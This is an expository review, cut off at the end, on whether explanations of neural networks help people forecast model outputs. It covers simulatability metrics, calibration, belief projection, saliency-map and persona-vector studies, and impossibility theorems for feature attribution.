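# Do explanations of neural networks help people predict what the networks will do, and how can this be tested?

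## Why an explanation might correct what people expect of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted until the program does some task well. No programmer wrote rules that a reader could look up, so a person who wants to know what the network will do with a new input has to run it or guess. Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, what a network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. One of several motives for this research is that a good description should help people predict what the network will do. Experimenters can test this by showing people an explanation, asking them to forecast outputs, and counting how many forecasts are correct.

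Without an explanation, people often guess wrong about what a network will do. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts an example from a post on the social network Mastodon. A user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Most people would expect the answer "drive", since the car has to be at the car wash, but Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking.

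*The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a controlled version, with a car wash 100 metres away and seven language models whose weights anyone can download (five Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI). For six of the seven, "walk" was the likelier answer under all six wordings of the question. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving. When the distance was varied, the answers shifted in nearly the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible. The six failing models switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Hiding the distance or contradicting it moved every model towards "drive", while changes to the stated goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake, calls it salience bias, meaning that the stated distance outweighs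 the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash.

According to that finding, the answer depends on the distance and hardly at all on the need to bring the car. Someone who had read this explanation could predict "walk" for a car wash 80 metres away and "drive" for one 5 kilometres away, and would be right about six of the models. The same reader would be wrong about GPT-OSS-120B, because an explanation describes only the model it came from. Experiments are needed to find out whether real readers use real explanations this way.

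### The argument, step by step

The *explained model* is the network whose behaviour an explanation should make predictable. A *predictor* is a person, or a language model used in place of one, that forecasts what the explained model will do. An *expectation* is the predictor's forecast for one input, together with the predictor's confidence in it. The case for explanations depends on five claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

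1. People act on their expectations of the model. Interviews and studies of people at work bear on this claim, and so do experiments that compare the decisions of people who forecast a model well with those of people who forecast it badly.
2. Those expectations are often wrong. To find out, experimenters collect forecasts before anyone has seen an explanation and compare them with what the model does.
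3. The explanation carries information about the model that the person lacked. Mathematicians can prove what a given kind of explanation is able to settle. Automated tests score descriptions of a network's internal parts, and interventions alter those parts to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.
4. The reader takes the information in. Here the test needs a reader, human or artificial, who has to put the explanation to use.
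5. Later expectations are more accurate. The direct test compares forecasts made with and without the explanation, preferably on inputs that the explanation did not mention and, at the hardest, on inputs of a kind nobody has tried.

A case from earlier work, described in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), shows why the first two claims matter. Researchers had trained a model to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A doctor would expect the model to assign them a higher risk, and the explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" would have corrected that expectation.

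An explanation can still fail to correct what people expect of a network. A true explanation may be too long to absorb, and a short one may leave out the inputs that matter. A person who can run the model on the input in question may also learn more by doing that than by reading an explanation.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini write in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) that researchers generally expect interpretability to come from a match between how a system behaves and the user's mental model, the picture a person uses to predict what the system will do. Much of what 22 practitioners at 20 companies told them fits this view. One chief technology officer said that explanation matters most when the human disagrees with the machine, because without one the human cannot learn anything from the disagreement.

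The practitioners described builders, domain experts and end users who each had their own understanding of the system and compared these understandings over many meetings, rather than a single person adjusting to a single model. When an understanding and the model disagreed, someone had to judge which was wrong. One consultant spoke of his clients' "superstitions", firm beliefs about their own business that the data did not support.

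These interviews mix two kinds of disagreement. A sales manager may think the model's forecast of demand is wrong, or she may fail to predict what the model will forecast. The argument that explanations can correct people's expectations concerns only failures to predict the model. In the car-wash case, people are right about the world but wrong about the chatbot. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because 17 of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers and nobody measured their forecasts. They show that practitioners recognise the problem, but not whether explanations solve it.

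Lipton objects that papers call models interpretable without defining the term. The motives they give include trust, causal discovery, robustness in new settings, useful information and fairness. Some papers use the word for transparency, meaning that a person can see how the model works. Others use it for post-hoc explanation, which accounts for an output after the fact and may not reveal how the model works. He also disputes the common belief that simple kinds of model are inherently interpretable, since a weighted sum over thousands of inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He recommends that anyone who claims interpretability define it, and that anyone who offers post-hoc explanations name an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. Helping people predict what a network will do is one such objective, though it covers only part of what people have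 wanted from interpretability.

### What an explanation consists of

Some explanations of neural networks describe what happens inside the network. When a network processes an input, each internal unit takes a value, called its *activation*, which measures how strongly the unit responds. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, either in a single unit or in a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. For example, a language model might have a feature whose activation is high whenever the text mentions a short distance.

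A *feature description* is a short text or set of images that shows what a feature responds to or does. For the imagined feature above, it is "mentions of short walking distances." A person can write a description after looking at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, but researchers often have a language model do this. The description may be too broad or too narrow. Even if it correctly describes when the feature is active, a reader may still not know how the feature affects the model's answer.

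Single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A *sparse autoencoder* is one remedy: a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the explained model as a small number of active features. In a standard form it takes a list of activations x, computes feature activations f, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

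ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns the weights W and b. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty drives most features to zero on any one input. An autoencoder might have 50,000 features and use 60 of them for a given word, and researchers hope that each of the 60 has a simple description.

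A *feature attribution* gives each "feature" of the input, such as a word or pixel, a score for how much it contributed to the output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. They explained that label with LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The positive weights for "funny" and "moment" plus the baseline came to 1.04, and the weight for "sucks" was −0.23.

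From those numbers, a reader can predict that the label will stay positive if someone swaps "sucks" for another mildly negative word and leaves "funny moment" alone. Hase and Bansal made almost exactly that change, and the label stayed positive. Before seeing an explanation, people predicted the label correctly three times out of six. With LIME or a second type of explanation, they were correct five times out of six. Hase and Bansal chose this example to show a success, and six answers are weak evidence, but the example illustrates the whole argument.

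### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

People value explanations for different qualities, and an explanation can have one without the others. It is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the network actually computes, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. Its *simulatability* is how accurately a reader can use it to predict the network's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the move to simulatability as a shift of attention from internal faithfulness to usefulness.

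Lipton uses the word "simulatable" differently. He calls a model simulatable when a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. No large network is simulatable in this sense, though many are predictable on many inputs. The experiments measure whether people can forecast what a model will do, a sense of the word that Hase and Bansal take from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

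A complete print-out of a network's weights is perfectly faithful. A computer could use it to predict every output, but it would not help a person predict any. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the suggestion that simulatability is faithfulness with the predictor restricted to people or language models, rather than any program.

People can also predict a model well while misunderstanding how it works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media feeds, each ranked by one of 25 hidden algorithms, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. One algorithm sorted by likes alone. Many participants believed that it also used retweets, replies or views, but they still predicted well because posts with many likes tend to have many of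 those too. Across the whole study, 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with how it worked. People with such mistaken beliefs will make errors when the patterns they rely on change, for example when posts with many likes no longer tend to have many retweets. A researcher who wants explanations to hold up after a *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of input the model meets, therefore has reason to care about faithfulness as well as forecasts.

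Plausibility is the least reliable of the three. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones. He notes that people have done the same, as when selection committees attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" that in fact reflected discrimination. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, an interval that includes zero. Asking readers whether an explanation helped is thus a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict the system's output.

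### Measuring whether forecasts improve

The usual measure is the *simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it)

Accuracy here is the share of inputs on which the predictor names the output that the explained model gave, whether or not that output correctly answers the underlying question. If the chatbot will answer "walk", then "walk" is the accurate prediction, even if it is a foolish answer.

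Experimenters measure gain in two main settings. In *forward simulation*, the predictor sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the input (a *counterfactual input*). The film-review test used counterfactual simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a harder variant, in which the person has to find an alteration that changes the output.

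The score people get before seeing explanations should be subtracted from their score afterwards, because they may predict a model well without help. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) calls this difference the "explanation effect". Its respondents reproduced the model's outputs well before they saw any explanations, and scored about the same afterwards. An experimenter who had measured only the later score would have credited the explanations with it. People can also predict an accurate model by assuming it is always right, if they know the true answers. Hase and Bansal therefore selected inputs on which the network was right and wrong equally often, so that this strategy would score only 50%.

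Accuracy leaves out confidence, and people act on confidence too. A doctor who is 60% sure what a model will do may check it, and one who is 90% sure may not. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a predictor is and how often the predictor is right. The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together, as the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

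Here pᵢ is the probability the predictor gave to an output, and oᵢ is 1 if the model produced that output and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 when the prediction is right and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 when it is wrong, so the average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If this person reads a persuasive explanation and starts to say 90% without becoming more accurate, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than before and worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

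In general, if a predictor is right a fraction *a* of the time and always states confidence *p*, the expected Brier score is a(1 − a) + (p − a)². The second term penalizes miscalibration, and it can outweigh a gain in accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 65% but raises confidence from 60% to 90%, the simulatability gain is five points, yet the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.29. At 90% confidence, accuracy would have to reach about 71% to match the original score. Overconfidence is also a practical concern. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists placed too much trust in the output of interpretability tools.

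### Changing the reader's expectation or changing the network

An explanation closes the gap between what people expect of a network and what it does by changing what they expect. Developers can also close the gap by making the network do what people already expect. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, a head of machine learning, did this with what she called shape constraints. Her team built a model whose output could never fall when a grade average or test score rose. They could then promise users that property, and users didn't have to study the model to know it.

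Popowski and colleagues argue for the same approach in ranking algorithms. Their participants got no explanations, only ranked posts and feedback on practice guesses. They predicted 85% of rankings correctly when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. For the other algorithms, they got 54% right, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, so even a complex algorithm can be predictable.

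Training can make a network easier to predict while making its explanations look less useful. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a language model so that its behaviour and the rules it states for that behaviour agree, by changing either the rules or the behaviour. Before this training, a predictor who had not seen the rules forecast the model's behaviour with 73.0% accuracy. Accuracy without the rules was 73.2% after training that changed the rules and 78.5% after training that changed the behaviour. The rise to 78.5% reduced the measured gain from the rules, because a gain score counts only the improvement over what a predictor can do without the explanation.

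Expectations that used to be right can also become wrong when a network changes. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that in July 2024, GPT-4o and the chatbots Kimi and Doubao gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. In a later poll, Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, all four models answered correctly, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Someone who expected these models to make the 2024 error would predict their answers incorrectly.

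Ordinary progress in models may not bring their behavior closer to what people expect. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better models behave more as people expect, and mostly found no such link. Its eight models judged whether one passage of text implies another sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset's contributors had written sentences to trick a model, then explained in their own words why the right answer was right and why the model might have gone wrong. The study treated the words these people picked out as the ones a human expects to drive the model's decision.

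For what did drive it, the researchers used a feature attribution method called integrated gradients. The method moves from a blank baseline input x′ to the real input x in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each part i of the input along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

They then correlated the two sets of word scores for each example and subtracted the correlation they got with an explanation written for another, randomly chosen example. They used the difference to measure how well human expectations agreed with the model.

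Three of the researchers marked the expected words by hand in 60 examples. On these, the small model BERT-base agreed best with people, at 0.39, and it answered 48% of the dataset's questions correctly. ELECTRA-Large was the most accurate model, at 58%, but its agreement was 0.20. Across all eight models, accuracy and agreement correlated (r = 0.42), but only because a crude bag-of-words model did badly on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04. The one exception was a measure that checked only which input words appeared in the explanation. It correlated with accuracy (r = 0.39) when the researchers computed it over every example that a model got wrong.

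The study has several weaknesses. The contributors were explaining whichever model they had just tricked, but Prasad and colleagues treated those explanations as expectations about all eight. Agreeing with a model about which words matter is also different from correctly predicting its output, and the models are very small by current standards. The researchers measured the gap between people and models but did not retrain any network to narrow it. They argued that developers should optimise models to do so, even if accuracy drops at first.

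## What people expect of a network before they see an explanation

People usually have some expectations of a network before they see an explanation of it. They have watched it answer a few questions, or used a similar system, or they assume that it makes decisions roughly as they would.

### Guessing where a model will succeed

People who see a chatbot solve one problem often draw conclusions about whether it can solve others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in these conclusions the *human generalization function*. It takes one question and the model's response to it, and gives a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer some other question correctly.

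The survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. MMLU supplied exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard supplied 22 tasks chosen because they are difficult for language models. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model.

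In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their minds. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they drew most of the next stage's questions from those pairs. They collected 18,972 examples and set aside 492 of them, each judged by at least eight people, for testing.

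People generalised in a fairly regular way. Given one test pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT scored the mind-changing pair higher 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's earlier answer was correct. The 81% probably overstates BERT's accuracy, because the test pairs came from the two extremes of its own ranking. BERT also predicted that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (an average probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). When a model gets an easy question wrong, people also doubt it on harder ones, whereas a right answer raises their expectations only a little.

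These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

performance = Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of questions given to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if not. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, but people may also give it questions that it cannot answer.

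Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user works out that A is good only for arithmetic, asks it ten arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. The same user decides that B is good at mathematics, asks it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 20 right answers out of 30. B does at least as well as A on every question, yet a third of its answers are wrong. B also gives twice as many right answers, so whether it is worse in practice depends on how much harm wrong answers do.

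Vafa and colleagues put that cost into their comparison of eight real models. With y = 1 for a correct answer, y = 0 for a wrong one, and b for the person's belief that the answer will be correct, each example scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The number α sets how much weight the score gives to doubting wrong answers. Each α represents a user who hands over a question only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, had the best (0.392).

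The reversal is the study's best-known result, but the gap at the 99% threshold is only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated it from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of beliefs that people had stated. The level of the scores is more striking than their order. When α is 99, a model's score is almost exactly the average doubt, 1 − b, on questions that it got wrong. All eight models scored near 0.38, which means that people would have put the chance of a correct answer at about 62% on questions that the models got wrong. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked the positions of players in a puzzle about a soccer team and then failed a nearly identical puzzle. Respondents who saw it solve the first puzzle became more confident about the second one.

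In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They also overestimated how well AI systems would do relative to their own performance.

The models in both studies are old, and a person who has used chatbots for years may generalise better than respondents did then. For this reason, Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time. The results of a later paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), are consistent with theirs. It compares people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence, using expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct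 in each group, and averages the gaps. The error was much lower for the models' confidence than for people's, across several models and on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mainly overconfident.

Mark Steyvers, the lead author, calls this the calibration gap in a statement from UC Irvine (2025). He distinguishes it from a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The participants had already read the models' usual explanations of their answers, but these left out information about reliability that the models' confidence scores contained. According to UC Irvine, changing the explanations can help people judge how uncertain an answer is.

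### Expecting a model to decide as people do

People can also be wrong about which answer a model will give. *Belief projection* is people's tendency to expect a model to make the same decision they would. In the car-wash example, a person who thinks driving is the obvious choice expects the chatbot to say "drive".

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory test of a closely related tendency. People predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user in a set of decision problems, and the experimenters compared these predictions with what people themselves chose and what GPT-4o chose. Their measure, fixed before they collected the data, places the average prediction on a scale from 0 (the average human choice) to 1 (GPT-4o's average choice). The predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

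This result helps separate two explanations for optimistic forecasts, that people assume AI is clever and that they expect it to choose as humans do. People who only assumed that AI is clever would not need to predict choices close to human ones. But the comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show whether each person projected their own choice or a general idea of what people do.

People's expectations of a chatbot differ in some ways from their expectations of another person. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) compares people's expectations when the same queries are put to a human and to an AI, and finds that they differ significantly. The queries were 50 questions from AITA, a Reddit forum whose users ask whether they behaved badly, and 48 pairs of statements about questions that may hide a wish for reassurance. Language models' assumptions about their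 users matched only the expectations people have of each other, with average scores above 0.72 for seeking validation. People may therefore assume that a model makes decisions as a human would, yet expect it to reply differently.

### How a reader interprets a saliency map

If readers start from their own view of a case, they may also compare an explanation with the one they would have given. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turned this idea into a formula that predicts what a reader will conclude. The paper studied image classifiers and *saliency maps*, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels that most influenced the network's label.

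Take a reader who must guess which of two labels the network gave an image x. Before seeing the map, the reader has a starting belief P(c | x) in each label c, which comes from projecting their own judgement. The reader then sees the map e and compares it with the map e′ that they would have drawn to justify each label. The theory measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 when they highlight entirely different ones:

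sim(e, e′) = Σᵢ eᵢe′ᵢ / (√Σᵢ eᵢ² · √Σᵢ e′ᵢ²)

The similarity determines how likely the reader thinks it is that someone would offer this map for that label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

The exponential comes from Roger Shepard's law of generalisation in psychology, according to which people extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become less alike. The constant λ says how quickly this happens, and it is the only number that the researchers had to fit. Finally the reader combines the starting belief with the likelihood by Bayes' rule:

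P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Suppose the reader gives "toaster" a probability of 0.73 and "quill" 0.27. The network's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the reader would draw for a toaster and 0.9 to the one they would draw for a quill. With λ = 3, the likelihoods are in the ratio exp(−2.1) to exp(−0.3), or about 0.12 to 0.74. The reader's probability for "quill" rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.09), or about 69%. The reader now expects the network to answer "quill", but may still think that the picture shows a toaster.

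The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on 89 images, of which the network, ResNet-50, had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose between the true label and a false one, which for the misclassified images was the network's own answer. One group of 41 people saw only the images, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers used these markings for e′ in the formula.

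Without maps, people's predictions matched the true label 73% of the time, although the network had picked it for only 34% of the images. Maps raised the accuracy of their predictions by about 14 percentage points on images the network got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points on images it got right. The average gain was 8 points, but 33 of the 89 maps lowered accuracy.

The average depends heavily on which images are chosen. If the effect on each kind of image stayed the same, maps would improve forecasts overall only for a network that errs on more than about 18% of images (3 / (14 + 3)). The maps would make people slightly worse at predicting a network that is right 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that the small loss on correct images is real, but a larger experiment might find no loss.

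The formula's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers from image to image (Spearman's ρ = 0.86). Some of this agreement was expected, since the formula starts from the answers of the group that saw no maps. But the formula also predicted people's answers significantly better than a version that ignores the map and repeats the starting belief, with a mean squared error lower by 0.014. It also did better than versions that compared maps pixel by pixel or did not follow Shepard's law, though its advantage over the pixel-by-pixel version was only 0.005. The theory thus explains some of what readers do with a map. However, using it requires collecting drawings from people for every image, and the study did not test it on explanations in words.

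The 73% figure is also consistent with the simpler possibility that people just expect the network to be right. On easy pictures, expecting the network to agree with you and expecting it to be correct lead to the same prediction.

### Choosing explanations for their effect on the reader

An explainer who can predict what a reader will conclude can choose explanations accordingly. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, built a system that does this. It shows a reader a few pictures from the network's training data and picks them with the help of an artificial reader, f_L:

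P(examples | y*, d*) ∝ f_L(y* | d*, examples)

In this formula, d* is the image in question and y* is the label that the explained model gave it. The system favors examples that would lead the artificial reader to the explained model's label, even when that label is wrong. For a choice between "barn" and "flagpole", it takes 1,000 random pairs of barn pictures and 1,000 random pairs of flagpole pictures, then scores the million possible sets of four. A set counts as helpful if, after seeing it, the artificial reader would give the explained model's label with a probability above 0.8.

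The system makes saliency maps on the same principle. It covers parts of the image with 1,000 random masks, measures how strongly the network still predicts the label with each one, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that preserved the label.

In the experiment, 631 participants each forecast the network's label for 150 images, again with two errors for every correct label. The 76 who saw no explanation were right 49.8% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. They forecast 85.3% of the network's correct labels but only 32.5% of its errors. Someone who knew every true label and always expected the network to agree would have forecast all of the correct labels and none of the errors, or 33% overall. The 66 who saw both helpful examples and maps were right 55.0% of the time. They forecast more of the errors (44.0%) but fewer of the correct labels (78.9%). By the same calculation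 as before, these explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the network erred on more than about 36% of images.

The most direct evidence that people project their own judgments onto the network comes from the effect of familiarity. Seven raters measured how familiar each pair of categories was by saying how confident they were that they could tell the two apart. When a pair was more familiar, participants predicted the network's correct labels better and its errors worse. This is what we would expect if people assume that pictures they find easy are also easy for the network. Saliency maps weakened both effects, which suggests that they helped people separate their own answer from the network's.

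Maps improved people's forecasts when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Helpful examples beat randomly chosen ones only when the network was right, and having examples made no significant difference across the whole experiment. The artificial reader's predictions likewise indicated which examples would help people when the network was right (β = 0.77) but not when it was wrong (β = −0.01). The method can therefore choose examples that confirm what people already expect, but it cannot identify examples that would reveal an error. This may be because the artificial reader was a version of the explained network.

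### What readers add to an explanation

Readers also fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that people understand AI through the everyday ideas they use for human behaviour, and that this causes much of the trouble with explanations. People explain someone's action by that person's beliefs and desires, what caused those beliefs, and what else contributed to the action.

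They illustrate this with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed an unseen bump threw it off the road. A reader will think that the car "believed" the limit was 50, that the debris caused this belief, and that the bump contributed to the crash but not to any belief. The reader will also imagine a contrasting case, such as the car driving at 20 with a clean camera, and can then predict what the car will do on other roads.

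Most explanation methods supply only some of these pieces. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive, and a feature attribution marks "Mexican" as the important word. One reader may conclude that the classifier responds to the names of countries, and another that it responds to types of food. They will make different predictions for "Best fish I've ever had!", and the attribution doesn't show which prediction is right.

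A true explanation can also mislead. For example, a network might label an animal a carnivore, with the explanation that it detected whiskers, when blades of grass set off the whisker detector. The network will then also label a whiskerless animal standing in grass a carnivore, but a reader who assumes that the whiskers in the picture set off the detector won't expect this. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this failure has nothing to do with faithfulness, because the explanation didn't include what set off the detector.

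They see three ways to reduce such errors. Developers can build models that behave as readers will assume, give further explanations until readers drop the wrong assumption, or convince readers that the system has no mind. They recommend that explanations state the contrasting case and let readers ask for more when a prediction fails. They support their argument with worked examples and earlier psychology research, but did not measure anyone's predictions with and without the missing pieces.

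### Forecasting a chatbot's personality

Many people now write their own instructions for a chatbot, called a system prompt, and have to guess what personality will result. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested whether measurements from inside the network could help people predict it. Their tool uses *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as empathy or toxicity. They computed these vectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

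For each of eight traits, another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its opposite. Claude also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama responded to every combination of prompt and situation, giving 400 responses per trait, while the researchers recorded its activations. GPT-4.1-mini rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that did not match their prompt. They averaged the activations over the words of each response, then over all the remaining responses for the trait and, separately, for its opposite. The persona vector b is the first average minus the second.

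To score a new system prompt, they took the activations a at its last token (a word or piece of a word) and measured how far these point in the direction of b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

They then divided by the length of b again and rescaled so that the most extreme prompts Claude could write for a trait and its opposite scored 1 and −1. The tool displayed the scores as a sunburst, a ring of wedges that extend further for stronger traits.

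The researchers checked the scores against 25 prompts per trait, which Claude had written to express the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It accounted for a little over half for encouragement and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and 34% for hallucination (making things up).

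Eighty people in the United States each designed a chatbot to give emotional support. After writing a prompt, they rated how strongly it would bring out each trait in the bot. Then 42 of them saw the sunburst and 38 did not, and everyone had ten minutes to chat with the bot and revise the prompt.

Each of the eight traits has two ends, which makes 16 labels. The researchers analysed 15, because no prompt produced a positive score for "toxic". People's forecasts correlated positively with the scores on all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But on 11 of them the average forecast was significantly too high or too low. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, though people also expected slightly less respect and slightly more antisocial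 behaviour than the scores indicated. The largest error was on seriousness, a neutral trait, where the chatbots scored far higher than people had forecast.

The sunburst made little difference. People who saw it revised their prompts about as often as those who did not (an average of 1.64 distinct prompts against 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar scores. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did report more trust in the chatbot (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.042) and rated the sunburst 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. The trust result is fragile because it was the only one of ten comparisons to reach significance, and the rise in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

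Participants made their trait forecasts only before they saw the sunburst, so the study did not measure simulatability gain, which is how much an explanation improves people's forecasts. It did measure how confident they were after seeing the display. Omitting a second forecast was a serious flaw because other experiments have found that explanations raise confidence more than accuracy.

A larger problem with the claim that people misjudged their chatbots is that the "actual" trait in each comparison was the persona score, which the tool computed from activations in a small model before the conversation began. Nobody rated what the chatbots went on to say. A participant who predicted a very empathetic chatbot, and then had a very empathetic conversation, would still count as wrong if the score was low. The validation does not solve this problem, because it compared scores with the trait levels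 Claude had aimed for when writing prompts, not with conversations.

A forecast of 8 out of 10 for empathy may not mean the same thing as a persona score of 0.8, so whether people expected "too much" also depends partly on the rescaling. Shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, which could make people who wrote long prompts look overoptimistic. Karny and colleagues warn that their rating scale may have pushed forecasts towards the extremes.

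One participant's experience suggests that the persona scores match the chatbot's behavior at least sometimes. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the display that the chatbot gave them low priority, and then received false information from it. The researchers saved every conversation, so they could test this directly by having raters score the chats for the eight traits and checking whether the participants' forecasts or the persona scores came closer to those ratings.

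## What can be proved about predicting behaviour from explanations

The results of the experiments described so far depend on which readers took part and which networks they saw. A proof can cover every reader, but it needs a definition of what it means to predict a network from an explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives one for feature attributions and proves that two of the most popular methods can leave readers unable to predict better than by guessing.

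They study questions about small changes to one input feature. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval. A hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted diagnosis. In both cases, someone has an input x and asks how the output changes when one feature j moves by up to some distance δ.

### Forecasting as a hypothesis test

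The reader in this framework knows the input and knows that the explained model belongs to some class of possible models, for example all neural networks of a certain size. The reader sees the attribution Φ and has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" (the null hypothesis) and "the output falls" (the alternative). A test is any rule h that turns an attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good it is:

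specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all models f that fit the null hypothesis

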